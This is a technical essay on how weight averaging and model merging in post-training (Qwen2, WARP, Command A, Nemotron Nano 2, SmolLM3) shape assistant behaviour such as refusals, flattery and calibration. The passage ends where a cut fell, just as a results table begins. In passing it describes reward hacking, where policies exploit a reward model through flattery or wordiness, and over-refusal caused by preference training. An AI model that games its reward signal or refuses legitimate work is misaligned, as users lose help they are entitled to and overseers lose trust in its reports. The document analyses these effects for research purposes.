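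Ai2's other safety results show why the comparison would be worth making. The larger Think model scored 65.3 on safety after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 released that model as Olmo 3, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which scored 83.6. The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, programming, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate category for safety. Ettinger and colleagues discuss mathematics, reasoning and instruction following in their summary of what the longer run improved, but do not mention the 15-point change in safety.

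That change shows that two checkpoints from one run, trained on the same dataset, can differ greatly in a disposition the developer was not directly training. It is not evidence that merging alters safety, because no merge was involved. If Ai2 had averaged checkpoints from that part of the run, the safety of the result could have depended heavily on which ones it used. The choice would probably matter less among neighbouring checkpoints late in a run.

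Later training can also overwrite a merge's effects. The Instruct model starts from the merged Think model, which scored 64.8 on safety. After the Instruct model's own SFT, in which about 5% of the prompts came from safety datasets, it scored 92.1. The score fell to 88.9 after DPO and ended at 89.5. Because safety scores changed so much after the merge, the merge coefficients probably have little influence on how often the finished Instruct model refuses, though they may have more on behaviours that the later data barely cover.

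Ai2's staff considered behaviour when choosing checkpoints, using informal questions they call "vibe tests". For the Instruct model, they began reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They also preferred shorter answers, even when that lowered benchmark scores somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues deserve credit for describing this selection for disposition, but a general account of staff preferences does not let anyone else check how a particular merge compared with its parents.

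Outsiders could make that comparison. For the Think merge, they would only need to run the same safety tests on the two parents and the merged model. The midtraining merge would take more work, because each parent would need its own post-training before its refusals would be informative. One SFT run at this size used 9,216 processor-hours, or about $18,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

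## Qwen2 and Gemma: averaging used to limit preference training

Meta and Ai2 averaged models mainly to raise their scores. Researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, have also used averaging to limit preference training. Their methods blend a model with earlier versions of itself while it learns what a judge prefers, so that it loses less of its earlier ability. A few numbers set how strongly averaging limits the training, and they also affect how much of the preference training remains in the finished model.

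### What preference training costs

Preference training can raise a model's reward but make it worse at other things, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mentions lower scores on standard tests, much longer answers and unexpected switches between languages.

A second problem is that too much preference training can damage the dispositions it is meant to improve. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) list garbled language, wordiness and flattery among the results. They add that preference training can also make a model's answers less varied, which can end with the model systematically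 refusing to answer.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far. Training then maximizes

reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from those of an anchor, normally the SFT model. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the anchor but stops it from learning much, while a small β lets it drift. Averaging can also limit this drift, by acting directly on the model's weights.

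### Qwen: a merge at every training step

The simplest way to do this is to finish preference training and then average the resulting model with the SFT model. Lu and colleagues, who work on Qwen at Alibaba, tried this first, but it lost too much of what preference training had gained, so they merged during training instead. Their Online Merging Optimizer replaces the ordinary optimizer, the part of a training program that turns each batch of examples into a change in the weights.

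Each training step works as follows:

1. An ordinary optimizer computes Δθ, the change it would make after seeing the current batch of preference data.
2. The program takes τ, the task vector of SFT (measured from the pretrained model), which stays the same throughout training.
3. In both Δθ and τ, the program keeps a random fraction p of the entries and sets the rest to zero.
4. It adds both to the current weights, in the proportion 1 − α to α.

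Written as a formula, with F for the random selection, the update is

θ(new) = θ(old) + (1 − α) F(Δθ) + α F(τ)

This version, OnDARE, adapts the DARE merging method but leaves out its rescaling step because that step made training numerically unstable. A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. Where Δθ and τ would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger of the two changes.

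Lu and colleagues originally wanted to merge the model's whole accumulated change with τ at every step, but that was also unstable and required an extra copy of the pretrained weights in memory. The final rule merges only the newest update.

At every step, the optimizer pushes the weights a little further in the direction that SFT took, however far they have already gone. This differs slightly from averaging with the SFT model, which moves the weights back towards that model.

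Lu and colleagues got the best average test score with α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would add only 0.05% of the original SFT change over a thousand steps, even if p were 1. Some of the benefit may therefore come from randomly discarding updates, which is all that OnDARE does when α is zero. OnDARE is stable even when it discards 99.95% of the update's entries at each step.

Yet the results were very sensitive to α. For values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, the smallest model's average score ranged from 7.4 to 41.8, and Lu and colleagues warn that a large α makes training unstable. Their explanation of the less extreme results is confusing because they say a larger α limits preference training more, which fits the formula, but then attribute rising preference scores at larger α to a weaker limit.

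### What the merging optimizer changed

Lu and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama 3 8B, training each with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4. They measured ability on twelve tests, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. To measure how well the models satisfied preferences, they used two further tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers.

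| Model | Ability average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen1.5 1.8B**, before DPO | 41.8 | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| DPO, then one linear merge with the starting model | 42.0 | 4.56 | 3.83 |
| DPO with OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| **Qwen1.5 7B**, before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| DPO, then one linear merge with the starting model | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
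| DPO with OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
| **Llama 3 8B**, before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| DPO, then one linear merge with the starting model | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| DPO with OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

OnDARE beat ordinary DPO on all three measures for every model, though by small margins. The alignment tax was also small in these experiments. Ordinary DPO did not lower any model's average ability score, but it did lower some scores in particular categories. For example, the smaller Qwen model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5, and the larger one's score for not mixing languages fell from 75.0 to 71.7.

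Lu and colleagues expected a one-off merge of two models to perform somewhere between them, which was their reason for merging during training instead. But the merged Qwen1.5 7B scored lower than both of its parents on both preference tests, and the merged Llama model scored lower than both parents in ability but higher than both on MT-Bench. These differences may be partly noise, but they are a reason not to assume that averaging a model with its starting point gives a milder version of that model.

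Lu and colleagues also tried merging only once every 5, 10, 50, 100 or 200 steps. As the gap between merges grew, MT-Bench scores fell markedly towards those of ordinary DPO, while ability scores changed less. The results also depended on the training method. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the larger Qwen model's ability average fell from 58.1 to 57.0 under OnDARE and to 57.3 under OnTIES. These losses were about as large as the gains in the main experiment.

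Merging helped most when the ordinary penalty was very weak. With β at 0.001, ordinary training lowered the larger Qwen model's MT-Bench score to 6.25, well below where it started, while training with OnTIES kept it above 6.9. This is evidence that merging can protect a model from damage by preference training, at least on the abilities tested. The tests did not cover refusals, flattery or admitting doubt, so they do not show which effects of preference training the merging weakened or strengthened.

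### What Alibaba discloses about Qwen

Alibaba used the method in released models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states in one sentence that the team used the Online Merging Optimizer to reduce the alignment tax. Preference training had two stages. The first used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the model trained on that pair. The sentence on merging follows the description of both stages and does not specify whether the team used the optimizer in one or both.

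The description also omits α, p and the choice between OnDARE and OnTIES. It gives more detail about SFT, including the number of passes through the data (two), the learning rate at the start and end, and the weight decay. Someone trying to repeat the work could not simply copy the merging settings from Lu and colleagues' published experiments, because the largest Qwen2 model has 72 billion weights, nine times as many as the largest model they tested.

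If Alibaba merged during the second stage, α also affected the answer pairs that the model generated and was later trained on, much as averaging may have affected Llama 3's training data.

According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used the optimizer again for Qwen2.5, in one pass of DPO over about 150,000 answer pairs. A further stage of reinforcement learning followed, and its description does not mention merging. As with Olmo 3, this later training could have overwritten the effects of merging.

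It is less clear whether Alibaba used merging for Qwen3 and later models. Its description of the four post-training stages for the largest Qwen3 models does not mention merging. Alibaba first trained these models on worked examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the third stage, a further round of SFT on examples with and without visible reasoning taught each model to answer either way, which a developer could also try to achieve by merging two models. The final stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

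The smaller Qwen3 models learned mostly from the outputs of larger ones, a process known as distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for Alibaba's vision-language models. For reinforcement learning, the team also had a preliminary checkpoint of the largest model answer each query that involved images 16 times, and discarded the queries it never answered correctly. The choice of checkpoint therefore helped determine which problems remained in the data. As with Llama 3, an averaged model could pass on its habits through its outputs, but there is no evidence that Alibaba averaged these teacher models.

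Less is public about Qwen3.5. *Qwen3.5*, a Hugging Face article on the model's architecture and training, describes reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated environments and calls the details sparse. Silence about merging would be weak evidence that a developer had stopped using it, because the disclosure for Qwen2 was only one sentence long.

### WARP: three kinds of averaging in one method

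WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) is Google DeepMind's more elaborate method for the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. WARP averages weights at three stages, each for a different reason.

First, it replaces the fixed SFT anchor in the KL penalty with a moving average of the policy itself. After each training step, the program updates the anchor:

θ(anchor) = (1 − μ) θ(anchor) + μ θ(policy)

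With μ = 0.01, the value Ramé and colleagues normally use, the influence of any one step on the anchor halves about every 69 steps. The anchor starts as the SFT model, so the penalty initially keeps the policy close to that model. As the anchor follows the policy, the policy can move further from the SFT model. The average affects the released model's weights by changing what the penalty allows, although the released model does not contain the average itself.

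Second, the developer trains several policies separately and merges them with SLERP. In the main experiments there were two, which differed only in the order of the prompts. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes that reinforcement learning made to each policy and Ω is the angle between them, the merged model is

θ(slerp) = θ(start) + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] δ₂

Ramé and colleagues found that Ω was close to 90°, so the two runs had changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. With equal shares (λ = 0.5), both coefficients are then about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain average.

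The merging method considerably affects how far the merged model ends up from its starting point. If two changes are at right angles and each has length 1, their plain average is at a distance of only 0.71 from the start, while the SLERP merge is at a distance of 1. With five such changes, the plain average would be at only 0.45. So a developer who averages preference-trained models also pulls the result back towards the SFT model, perhaps without intending to. In the experiments, SLERP gave higher rewards than plain averaging, with slightly more drift.

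Third, WARP deliberately moves the merged model back towards the start, using the same interpolation that researchers introduced for image models, with η as the coefficient:

θ(η) = (1 − η) θ(start) + η θ(slerp)

Ramé and colleagues normally use η = 0.3, which keeps 30% of the merged change. They then repeat all three stages, starting from the resulting model.

### More reward for the same drift

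Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B. They judged each version by its reward and its KL divergence from the SFT model, which they treat as a measure of forgetting. A method is better if it reaches a higher reward at the same KL.

Without any penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but so did KL, which reached 200 after about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps, when the run was stopped. With a fixed SFT anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. These values are on the reward model's own scale, so the minus signs have no special meaning. The moving anchor gave a better balance of reward and drift than these runs.

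Moving the merged model back towards the start improved the balance between reward and KL again, with KL falling proportionally more than the reward as η fell. This is probably because, for small changes in the weights, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to η, while KL grows roughly with η². At η = 0.3, the model would keep 30% of the gain in reward with only 9% of the KL, though real models will not follow this exactly.

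Merging more policies, up to five, also helped. So did repeating the procedure, although the improvements became smaller over the five rounds.

The policies were trained to score well on the reward model, so its scores are not an independent check on these results. Ramé and colleagues therefore also compared the models' answers with those of other models, on a scale where 0.5 means slightly better, 1 better and 1.5 much better. A single policy with a moving anchor averaged 0.07 against Mixtral, a larger open model. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three, 0.16 after four and 0.17 after five. The reward results kept improving in the last two rounds but the comparisons did not, as would be expected if the later gains came partly from fitting the reward model rather than from better answers.

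WARP also did better than Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 on six tests of ability. It scored 66.8% against 55.6% on school mathematics, and 57.6% against 56.4% on a broad knowledge test. The released model came from a different training process, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The six tests do not measure flattery or refusals, although Ramé and colleagues give both as reasons for concern about preference training. The paper does separately examine whether WARP favours long answers.

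These experiments show that Google DeepMind developed WARP on a Gemma model, but not how it trained any released version of Gemma. An outsider who knew that a particular release used WARP would still need the number of policies, the number of rounds and the value of η in each round to reconstruct the procedure.

### Averaging the judge

In WARM, an earlier method from several of the same researchers, a developer trains several reward models, averages their weights and uses the averaged model to score answers during preference training. Ramé and colleagues say the aim is to make the reward more efficient to compute, more robust and more reliable.

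Averaging can change which answer wins. Suppose two reward models score three answers to the same question, and suppose for simplicity that averaging their weights averages their scores:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and detailed | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Helpful, with one clear caveat | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious, with many caveats | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The first reward model would train the assistant to be confident, and the second to be cautious. Their average would train it to give the middle answer, which neither ranks first. This can happen without any change to the human judgements the reward models learned from.

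In this example the averaged reward model seems to score answers better than either of the models that went into it. We would generally expect this, because a quirk that only one reward model has will have less effect on the average, so a policy gains less by exploiting it. But averaging does not weaken a mistake that all the reward models share. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will probably reward it to some extent, and so will the average.

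Averaging a reward model also leaves less of a trace in the released model than averaging the assistant's own weights does. The reward model's weights do not go into the assistant, so an outsider could not find them there, even with every checkpoint of the assistant. The same is true of the reward models Meta averaged for Llama 3.

### How much of the preference training survives

In WARP, η directly determines how much of the change from preference training the model keeps. If two policies' changes are at right angles and η = 0.3, each policy contributes 0.3 × 0.71, or about 21% of its change, in a single round. At η = 0.8, each would contribute about 57%. Two developers who chose different values of η could use the same preference data, reward model and trained policies, and still release models that keep very different amounts of what those policies learned.

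A smaller η does not weaken every lesson equally. Suppose again that a model refuses a request when some internal score is positive, and that the score changes in proportion to η. Preference training has taught the model to refuse three kinds of request that the SFT model accepted:

| Request | Score before preference training | Score at η = 1 | Model refuses when η is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +9 | 0.10 |
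| B | −1 | +2 | 0.33 |
| C | −1 | +0.5 | 0.67 |

The model refuses only A at η = 0.3, A and B at 0.5, and all three at 0.8. The strongly learned refusal remains at almost any setting, but the weakly learned one is lost unless the developer keeps most of the change.

The designers reply that the full-strength model is the wrong standard. Ramé and colleagues point out that their reward model is accurate only for answers fairly close to the SFT model's, and that a policy can exploit it further away. On this view, a model at η = 1 has learned the intended lessons along with some tricks for getting a high score, and moving it back toward the SFT model removes more of the tricks than of the lessons. Developers also have to choose some strength for preference training, and stopping earlier or raising β would likewise change how much of it the model retained.

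This is a strong argument for limiting preference training this way, and merging several policies makes it stronger. The SLERP merge counts a change once for each policy that has it, so with the settings above, the model keeps about 42% of a change that two policies share and 21% of a change found in only one. The merge therefore weakens a trick that only one policy discovered, relative to what both learned. But both policies trained against the same reward model, so they could easily have discovered the same trick, and the merge would then preserve it as much as a shared change that the developer wanted.

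The argument is less useful for choosing η. Reward and KL, like loss, are averages that can hide a change in one small class of requests. Ramé and colleagues write that repeated rounds of WARP would require repeated safety assessments, and that the method does not solve other problems of preference training.

Such assessments could include η with little extra work, because trying another value needs no retraining. Ramé and colleagues already compared reward and KL at six values of η from 0 to 1. Testing the same six models for refusals, flattery and honesty would show which trained behaviours remain at each value. Other researchers have similarly measured calibration and toxicity while merging models back towards their base.

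## Command A, Nemotron Nano 2 and SmolLM3: merging separately trained specialists

Alibaba and Google DeepMind blended a model with earlier versions of itself. In 2025 three other developers described training separate models to be good at different things and then merging them. Some of these specialists were trained for a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or being pleasant to talk to. Such a specialist's share of the merge helps determine how strongly the released model shows that disposition.

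### Command A: six specialists, merged twice

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes its method in *Command A* (2025). The model has 111 billion weights, and its post-training went as follows:

1. Cohere trained the pretrained model to follow instructions.
2. From this Instruct model, it trained six specialists by SFT. They covered code, mathematics, languages, safety, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
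3. It merged the six into one model.
4. From the merged model, it trained six new specialists in the same areas, this time by preference training or other reinforcement learning.
5. It merged those six.
6. It "polished" the result with more SFT and preference training.

This arrangement let separate teams work at the same time, each with its own data and settings. It also let Cohere rebalance the model afterwards without retraining.

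Both merges were weighted averages, and staff found the coefficients by hand. When a mixture did poorly in one area, they raised the share of the specialist for that area. They also tried small changes to the best mixture so far. About 500 measurements informed the final model, and running them took far more computing than the merging did. Cohere also tried SLERP and task vectors but found no significant improvement over plain averaging.

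Raising a specialist's share usually improved the merged model in that area, but predicting which other areas would get worse was much harder. Staff therefore also made merges that left out one specialist at a time, to find any that made the merged model worse in other areas. Small formatting differences between the teams' data could cause this. Cohere responded by training every specialist on some data from the other areas, and concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than having the best possible specialist in each area.

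Several of the six specialists were themselves merges. The code team averaged the best two or three random seeds at each SFT stage, and later blended its reinforcement-learning model with that model's parent, much as in WARP. The languages team averaged seeds after SFT, but found that doing so after preference training did not help. If the code specialist had a 0.2 share of the final merge and was an equal average of two seeds, each seed's share would be 0.1. A complete recipe for Command A would have to list these inner merges as well as the two main ones.

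According to *Command A*, merging lowered scores by only 1.8% on average compared with the best specialists, and most scores stayed within 2.5%. Code scores fell the most. Even large changes to the coefficients usually moved performance in an area by just 2–3%, so large swings from merging at this size seem unlikely.

But averages like these can hide larger changes in narrow skills. The code specialist correctly translated 64.6% of test programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, while the finished Command A translated 55.7%. On a test of editing code in several languages, the finished model scored 14.7% and the specialist 8.9%. These comparisons include the effects of polishing, so they do not isolate the merge. Still, a nine-point change would matter a great deal if it were in how the model handles requests about self-harm.

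### The safety specialist's share

In the merges at Meta and Ai2, the parent models mostly had the same purpose, and any change in dispositions was a side effect. Cohere, by contrast, trained its safety specialist to change what the model refuses and how, for example by not apologising when it refuses to produce unsafe content. Choosing the specialist's share of the merge is therefore a direct decision about the merged model's dispositions.

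Because the coefficients add up to 1, changing another specialist's share can change the safety specialist's too. Suppose the safety specialist has a share of 0.20 and the other five have 0.16 each. If staff raise the code specialist's share to 0.30 to improve the merged model's coding, and shrink the rest in proportion, the safety specialist's share falls to 0.20 × 0.70/0.84, or about 0.17. Its contribution has fallen by a sixth, although nobody was trying to change the model's safety.

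An equal merge of six specialists keeps only a sixth of each one's change, except where several changed in the same direction. The scores probably held up as well as they did because the Instruct model already had many of the skills and each specialist had seen some of the others' data. The amount of safety data that the code and mathematics teams included could therefore matter as much as the safety specialist's share of the merge.

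Giving the safety specialist a larger share would not simply produce more refusals, because Cohere also trained it to answer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Cohere found that SFT was better at making the model safer, while preference training was crucial for limiting needless refusals. In the preference stage, it gave equal weight to SFT on safety data and training on preference pairs that rewarded helpfulness. The safety specialist's share might therefore have had different effects in the two merges.

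Cohere gives no safety scores for the specialists or the merged models in its discussion of merging, so it is unclear how much of the safety training survived merging. The finished model scored 70.4% on Cohere's measure of safe responses and refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of needless refusal. Other researchers have measured such trade-offs directly by merging specialists in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

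### What polishing repaired

Cohere says the polishing stage was meant to fix any faults that merging had introduced and to bring the model closer to what people prefer. The stage started with SFT on answers chosen by rejection sampling, with four answers per prompt. It then alternated between preference training on fixed pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on new answers, until human ratings stopped improving.

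Human annotators compared the model's answers, before and after polishing, with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| Prompts | Merged model | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The gain in code is the most convincing, because it is much larger than the noise expected from 300 prompts. Code is also where merging had done the most damage. But polishing was substantial extra training, and it would probably have raised these scores even if merging had done no harm. Another test in *Command A* gives better evidence that training can repair the damage. A few SFT steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, brought many of the merged model's scores up to or above the specialists' level. Cohere's explanation is that merging keeps the skills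 but leaves them slightly mismatched.

Polishing also affected the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully more than any other stage did. The merge coefficients therefore probably influence the finished Command A's refusals less than they influenced the unpolished model's, as with Olmo 3's Instruct model. They should still have some influence, because Cohere added a penalty during reinforcement learning that kept the weights close to a reference model's.

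The first merge may also have a lasting effect, because all six of the later specialists started from it. The second merge therefore keeps all of the first merge and adds only a share of what each specialist learned afterwards.

### Nemotron Nano 2: halfway between reasoning and chat

NVIDIA merged fewer checkpoints and reports more of the numbers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights that NVIDIA trained along several branches after SFT. One checkpoint was stronger at reasoning and another at chat, and NVIDIA interpolated between them. It tried every coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and found that values around 0.5 gave a good trade-off. The paper does not give the exact value used or the scores of the nine mixtures.

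NVIDIA merged checkpoints again when it made a smaller version. It cut the 12-billion-parameter model to 9 billion parameters by removing some layers and other parts, then used distillation from the larger model to restore the lost ability. Distillation could also have passed on any habits that the first merge had produced. After further training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the model's answers more appealing to people. This improved chat but lowered other scores, so NVIDIA averaged the checkpoints from before and after that stage, with a coefficient of 0.5.

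The final model therefore keeps exactly half of the weight change from its last round of preference training. As in the last step of WARP, this may remove behaviors that the training taught only weakly. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, the merge recovered the lost benchmark scores. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, tool use, instruction following and chat, but not refusals or honesty.

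Little of the training targeted those dispositions. NVIDIA lists about 2,000 safety examples among the roughly 11.5 million in its SFT data. No training followed the final merge, so its effects carried over unchanged into the released model.

### SmolLM3: a tenth of an older checkpoint

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that had lost some of its ability to use long documents. Staff traced the loss to an earlier stage of training on reasoning. Preference training with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO, had not helped either, because its examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens.

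Rather than retrain the model, the team averaged its APO checkpoints into a soup and mixed in a checkpoint from mid-training that handled long documents well:

θ(final) = 0.9 × θ(soup) + 0.1 × θ(long context)

Merging restored the SmolLM3 base model's score on RULER, a test of long-document skills, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Hugging Face says the merged model kept its performance on a wide range of tasks, and released it without further training.

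The older checkpoint contributed skill with long documents, but it had not been through APO, so mixing it in also moved the model a tenth of the way back towards weights without that preference training. This small shift may have had no noticeable effect on how the model treats users. The published tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, languages and instruction following, so they would probably not have detected a change in refusals or flattery.

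In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri followed SmolLM3's data and stages with a small Llama 3.2 model but did not merge anything, which shows how easily an outside reproduction can omit that step. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the share of school mathematics problems the model solved rose from 37% to as much as 72%, while its instruction following fell slightly from its earlier peak. Siri suggests merging as a "safety valve" that could recover assistant behaviour while keeping the gains in mathematics. This is reasonable, but instruction-following scores alone would not show whether merging had recovered that behaviour.

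### What each developer discloses

| Merge | Parents | Coefficients | Are the parents public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A, both main merges | Six specialists each time | Not given | Not among the announced releases |
| Nemotron Nano 2, 12 billion | A reasoning checkpoint and a chat checkpoint | About 0.5 each | Not among the announced releases |
| Nemotron Nano 2, 9 billion | Checkpoints before and after the last preference training | 0.5 each | Not among the announced releases |
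| SmolLM3 | A soup of APO checkpoints and a long-context checkpoint | 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes, but not every checkpoint in the soup |

Cohere explains its reasoning at greater length than the other two and is the only one to describe a safety specialist. But outsiders have neither that specialist's weights nor its share of the merge, so they can't tell how it affected the merged model. NVIDIA's coefficients are more useful, but without the parent models, nobody outside the company can test different values.

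The SmolLM3 team has released both the soup and the long-context checkpoint, so an outsider can check the merge coefficients with the same subtraction that works for Ai2's merges. They can then build a version with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 and compare its behaviour.

### Specialists trained by reinforcement learning conflict less

How well specialists merge depends partly on how their developers trained them. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of specialists, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. Each set covered mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. In the main experiment, they started from Llama 3.1 8B, merged the specialists in pairs, and measured how much of each specialist's original score the merged model kept.

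Under plain averaging, the reported average loss is 22% for SFT models and 17% for models trained by reinforcement learning. With TIES, the losses are 19% and 7.1%. The gap between the two kinds of model is probably larger, because the five scores for the unmerged SFT models average 65.1, not the 61.5 in the table. With the corrected average, the SFT losses are 26% under plain averaging and 23% with TIES.

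The difference was greatest in instruction following. In a three-task version of the experiment, SFT models merged with TIES lost 28.7% of their score, while models trained with any of three kinds of reinforcement learning lost 0.3% to 2.6%. The pattern also held for a smaller and a larger base model.

One reason is that reinforcement learning changed the weights much less. For mathematics, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to the training text. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which are already likely under its current weights, while SFT pushes it towards text from elsewhere. When they used SFT on the model's own answers, the length was 2.36. Updates in reinforcement learning also shrink as the model masters a task and its answers earn similar rewards. Reinforcement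 learning also trains the model on bad answers as well as good ones, and in a separate test this reduced conflicts further.

Random changes of the same size as the merge did little harm to either kind of model, but moving an SFT model towards the merge harmed it. The direction of the other specialist's changes must therefore have mattered, as well as the distance.

It is uncertain how far this applies to dispositions, because a program could check the answers in all five tasks, and none involved refusals, flattery or admitting doubt. Cohere's safety specialist also learned from fixed preference pairs and SFT examples, not mainly from answers it generated during training. If the explanation is right, a safety specialist trained that way could conflict with the others more than a mathematics specialist trained by reinforcement learning, and so lose more of what it learned in the merge.

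### Distillation instead of merging

Some developers still merged specialists in 2026. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model that combines three specialists trained by reinforcement learning, one each for following instructions, calling software functions and general use. The developers merged them in sequence with SLERP and chose the coefficients by grid search. The coefficients differed between groups of weights within each layer, so a single share per parent would not be enough to describe the merge.

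Many model reports from 2026 describe a different way to combine specialists, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The new model, or student, writes an answer to a prompt. At each token, a specialist acting as teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two, which for each position is

KL = Σ π(student) × log[π(student) / π(teacher)]

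The sum runs over every possible next token, and π is the probability that a model gives it. Each prompt normally goes to one teacher, so a mathematics specialist supervises mathematics and a programming specialist supervises code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using this method to combine specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it with twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) with seven. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) applies it with four teachers to a model small enough to run on a phone.

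NVIDIA seems to have moved in this direction too. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra among those that describe using several teachers. For areas that no specialist covered, NVIDIA used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher, so that the student would not lose what it had already learned. SmolLM3's developers had a similar aim when they gave an older checkpoint a tenth of the weight in their merge.

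Distillation has an advantage when specialists have drifted too far apart to merge well. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) says this can happen when they get further training on different subjects before post-training. It instead keeps the specialists as separate parts of a larger network and trains a small router to choose between them. Another option is to train one model on each skill in turn, as Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. They warn that the order of training does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights.

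Developers who replace the merge with another method still make a decision about the model's dispositions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers, one for reasoning and tasks that involve taking actions, and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher supervises. If a programming task also raises a safety problem, one teacher could train the student to refuse and the other could train it to continue. The rule for assigning prompts and the number of prompts of each type help set each teacher's influence on the student, much as coefficients set each specialist's influence in a merge.

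That decision can be easier for an outsider to see. In MNN-Pocket, each training example's source dataset determines its teacher, so someone with the labelled data could work out how much of the training each teacher supervised. But the released model contains none of the teachers' own weights for an outsider to find, just as it would contain none of an averaged reward model's.

Some developers use both merging and distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) points out that specialists from one base model can be either merged or distilled. In *Branch and Consolidate*, the student starts as a merge of the specialists, because this makes its answers more like theirs from the start. Distillation can then correct what the merge got wrong, but only in areas where a specialist teaches. The method also uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher, to keep the student close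 to where it started. If the merge had made the model more willing to flatter users, for instance, that teacher would help preserve the habit.

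## Experiments that vary only the merge coefficient

Developers who merge models for release usually change the data, the parent models and the coefficients within one project, so their results rarely show the coefficients' effect. Some researchers have instead kept the parents fixed and changed only how they combined them. Merges of the same parents derive from the same training data, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the merging.

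Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran a detailed experiment of this kind in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They merged assistants from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, each with its own base model, and varied the assistant's share, λ, from 0.1 to 0.9. They mainly used SLERP, but other merging methods gave similar curves.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. On a multiple-choice test, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it picks.

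The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 with 50% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

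Post-training made calibration worse in every model Hu and colleagues tested. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, calibration error rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.53 in the assistant because the assistant was overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence in the Gemma family rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

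Calibration is the closest these experiments come to measuring whether a model expresses uncertainty, but it is an indirect measure because it is based on the model's internal probabilities, not on what the model writes. An assistant with a high calibration error could still tell a user that it isn't sure.

### The best merge depends on what the developer measures

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave these results:

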